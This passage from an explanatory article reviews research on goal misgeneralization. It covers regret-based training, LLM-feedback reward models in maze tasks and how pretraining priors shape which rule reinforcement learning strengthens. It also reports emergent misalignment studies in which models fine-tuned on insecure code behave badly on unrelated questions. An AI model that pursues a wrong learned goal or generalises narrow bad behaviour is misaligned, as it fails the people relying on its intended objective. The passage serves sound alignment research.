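where $V$ is the expected return. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce it. In the example, the adversary would choose only levels in which the goals come apart, so the agent's regret would be 0.9 instead of 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.02 of the best worst-case regret also comes within 0.02 of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

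The theorem covers which policies the objective permits and explicitly leaves out inductive bias, which still decides among the policies within the tolerance. The guarantee also requires that the designer can generate levels that separate the goals and that the reward is correct in those levels. In tests on generated grid mazes, agents trained on randomly sampled levels learned the wrong goal. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they still failed in some cases because they didn't always find the policy that the theorem describes.

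Changing the reward without changing the levels has a basic limitation. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained an agent in the mazes with cheese near the corner. Two thirds of the way through training, they ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of runs. They trained a reward model on 1,800 comparisons and used it for the rest of the agent's training, still in the original mazes.

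Agents trained this way did better in new mazes for seven sizes of the region around the corner, with the largest gain at size 4. The method did not help with a region of size 1, because the cheese was always in the corner and the new reward could never penalise an agent for ignoring cheese elsewhere. A better reward helps only if the agent encounters situations in which the two goals require different actions.

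### Agents that start from a language model

Developers also build agents by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained language model. Untrained transformers already favour compressible text, but pretraining replaces their random weights with weights fitted to a huge body of writing. A rule's probability under random weights is then a poor guide to how easily the model can learn it. Sterkenburg and colleagues observed that simplicity depends on the language of description. Pretraining in effect changes that language, so a model that already represents the concept of a coin may need only a small change to pursue one.

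A toy calculation shows how strongly the starting point can matter. Suppose a model chooses strategy $i$ with probability $p_i$, given by a softmax over adjustable scores $z_i$, and that strategy earns reward $r_i$. Following the gradient of the average reward $\bar r$ changes the scores at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Suppose the model initially follows the intended rule 8% of the time and a substitute rule 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both rules earn a reward of 1, and failure earns 0. By the time training has reduced the failure rate to 1%, the model follows the intended rule 97.9% of the time and the substitute 1.1%. The ratio has grown from 4 to about 88 because training reinforces the more common rule more often. If the starting figures were reversed, the model would end up following the substitute 97.9% of the time.

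This calculation doesn't include the complexity of the rules. Complexity may have affected the starting probabilities through pretraining, but so did the training text. Real models are more complicated, because strategies share parameters and practising one can also strengthen another.

Experiments on emergent misalignment provide some evidence about which rule a model learns in fine-tuning when several fit, though they use narrow training examples, not reward from a task. In these experiments, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. The examples fit both a rule of behaving badly only in the narrow setting and a rule of behaving badly in general. Calling the general rule simpler because it needs no exception for other topics would again assign simplicity after the result is known.

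In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow solution by varying the learning schedule for one such dataset. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well while staying better aligned on other questions. The narrow solution may exist, but changing the schedule did not reach it. They could also predict fine-grained differences in the fine-tuned model's alignment from the starting model's activations on the evaluation questions alone. This suggests that the starting model partly determines where the bad behaviour spreads.

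Such experiments are easy to misread. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a small number of good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but the main cause was a difference in response length. When the lengths were matched and the content kept the same, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. As with the colour grids in the maze, the effect of an incidental property of the data had looked like a preference between two broad kinds of behaviour.
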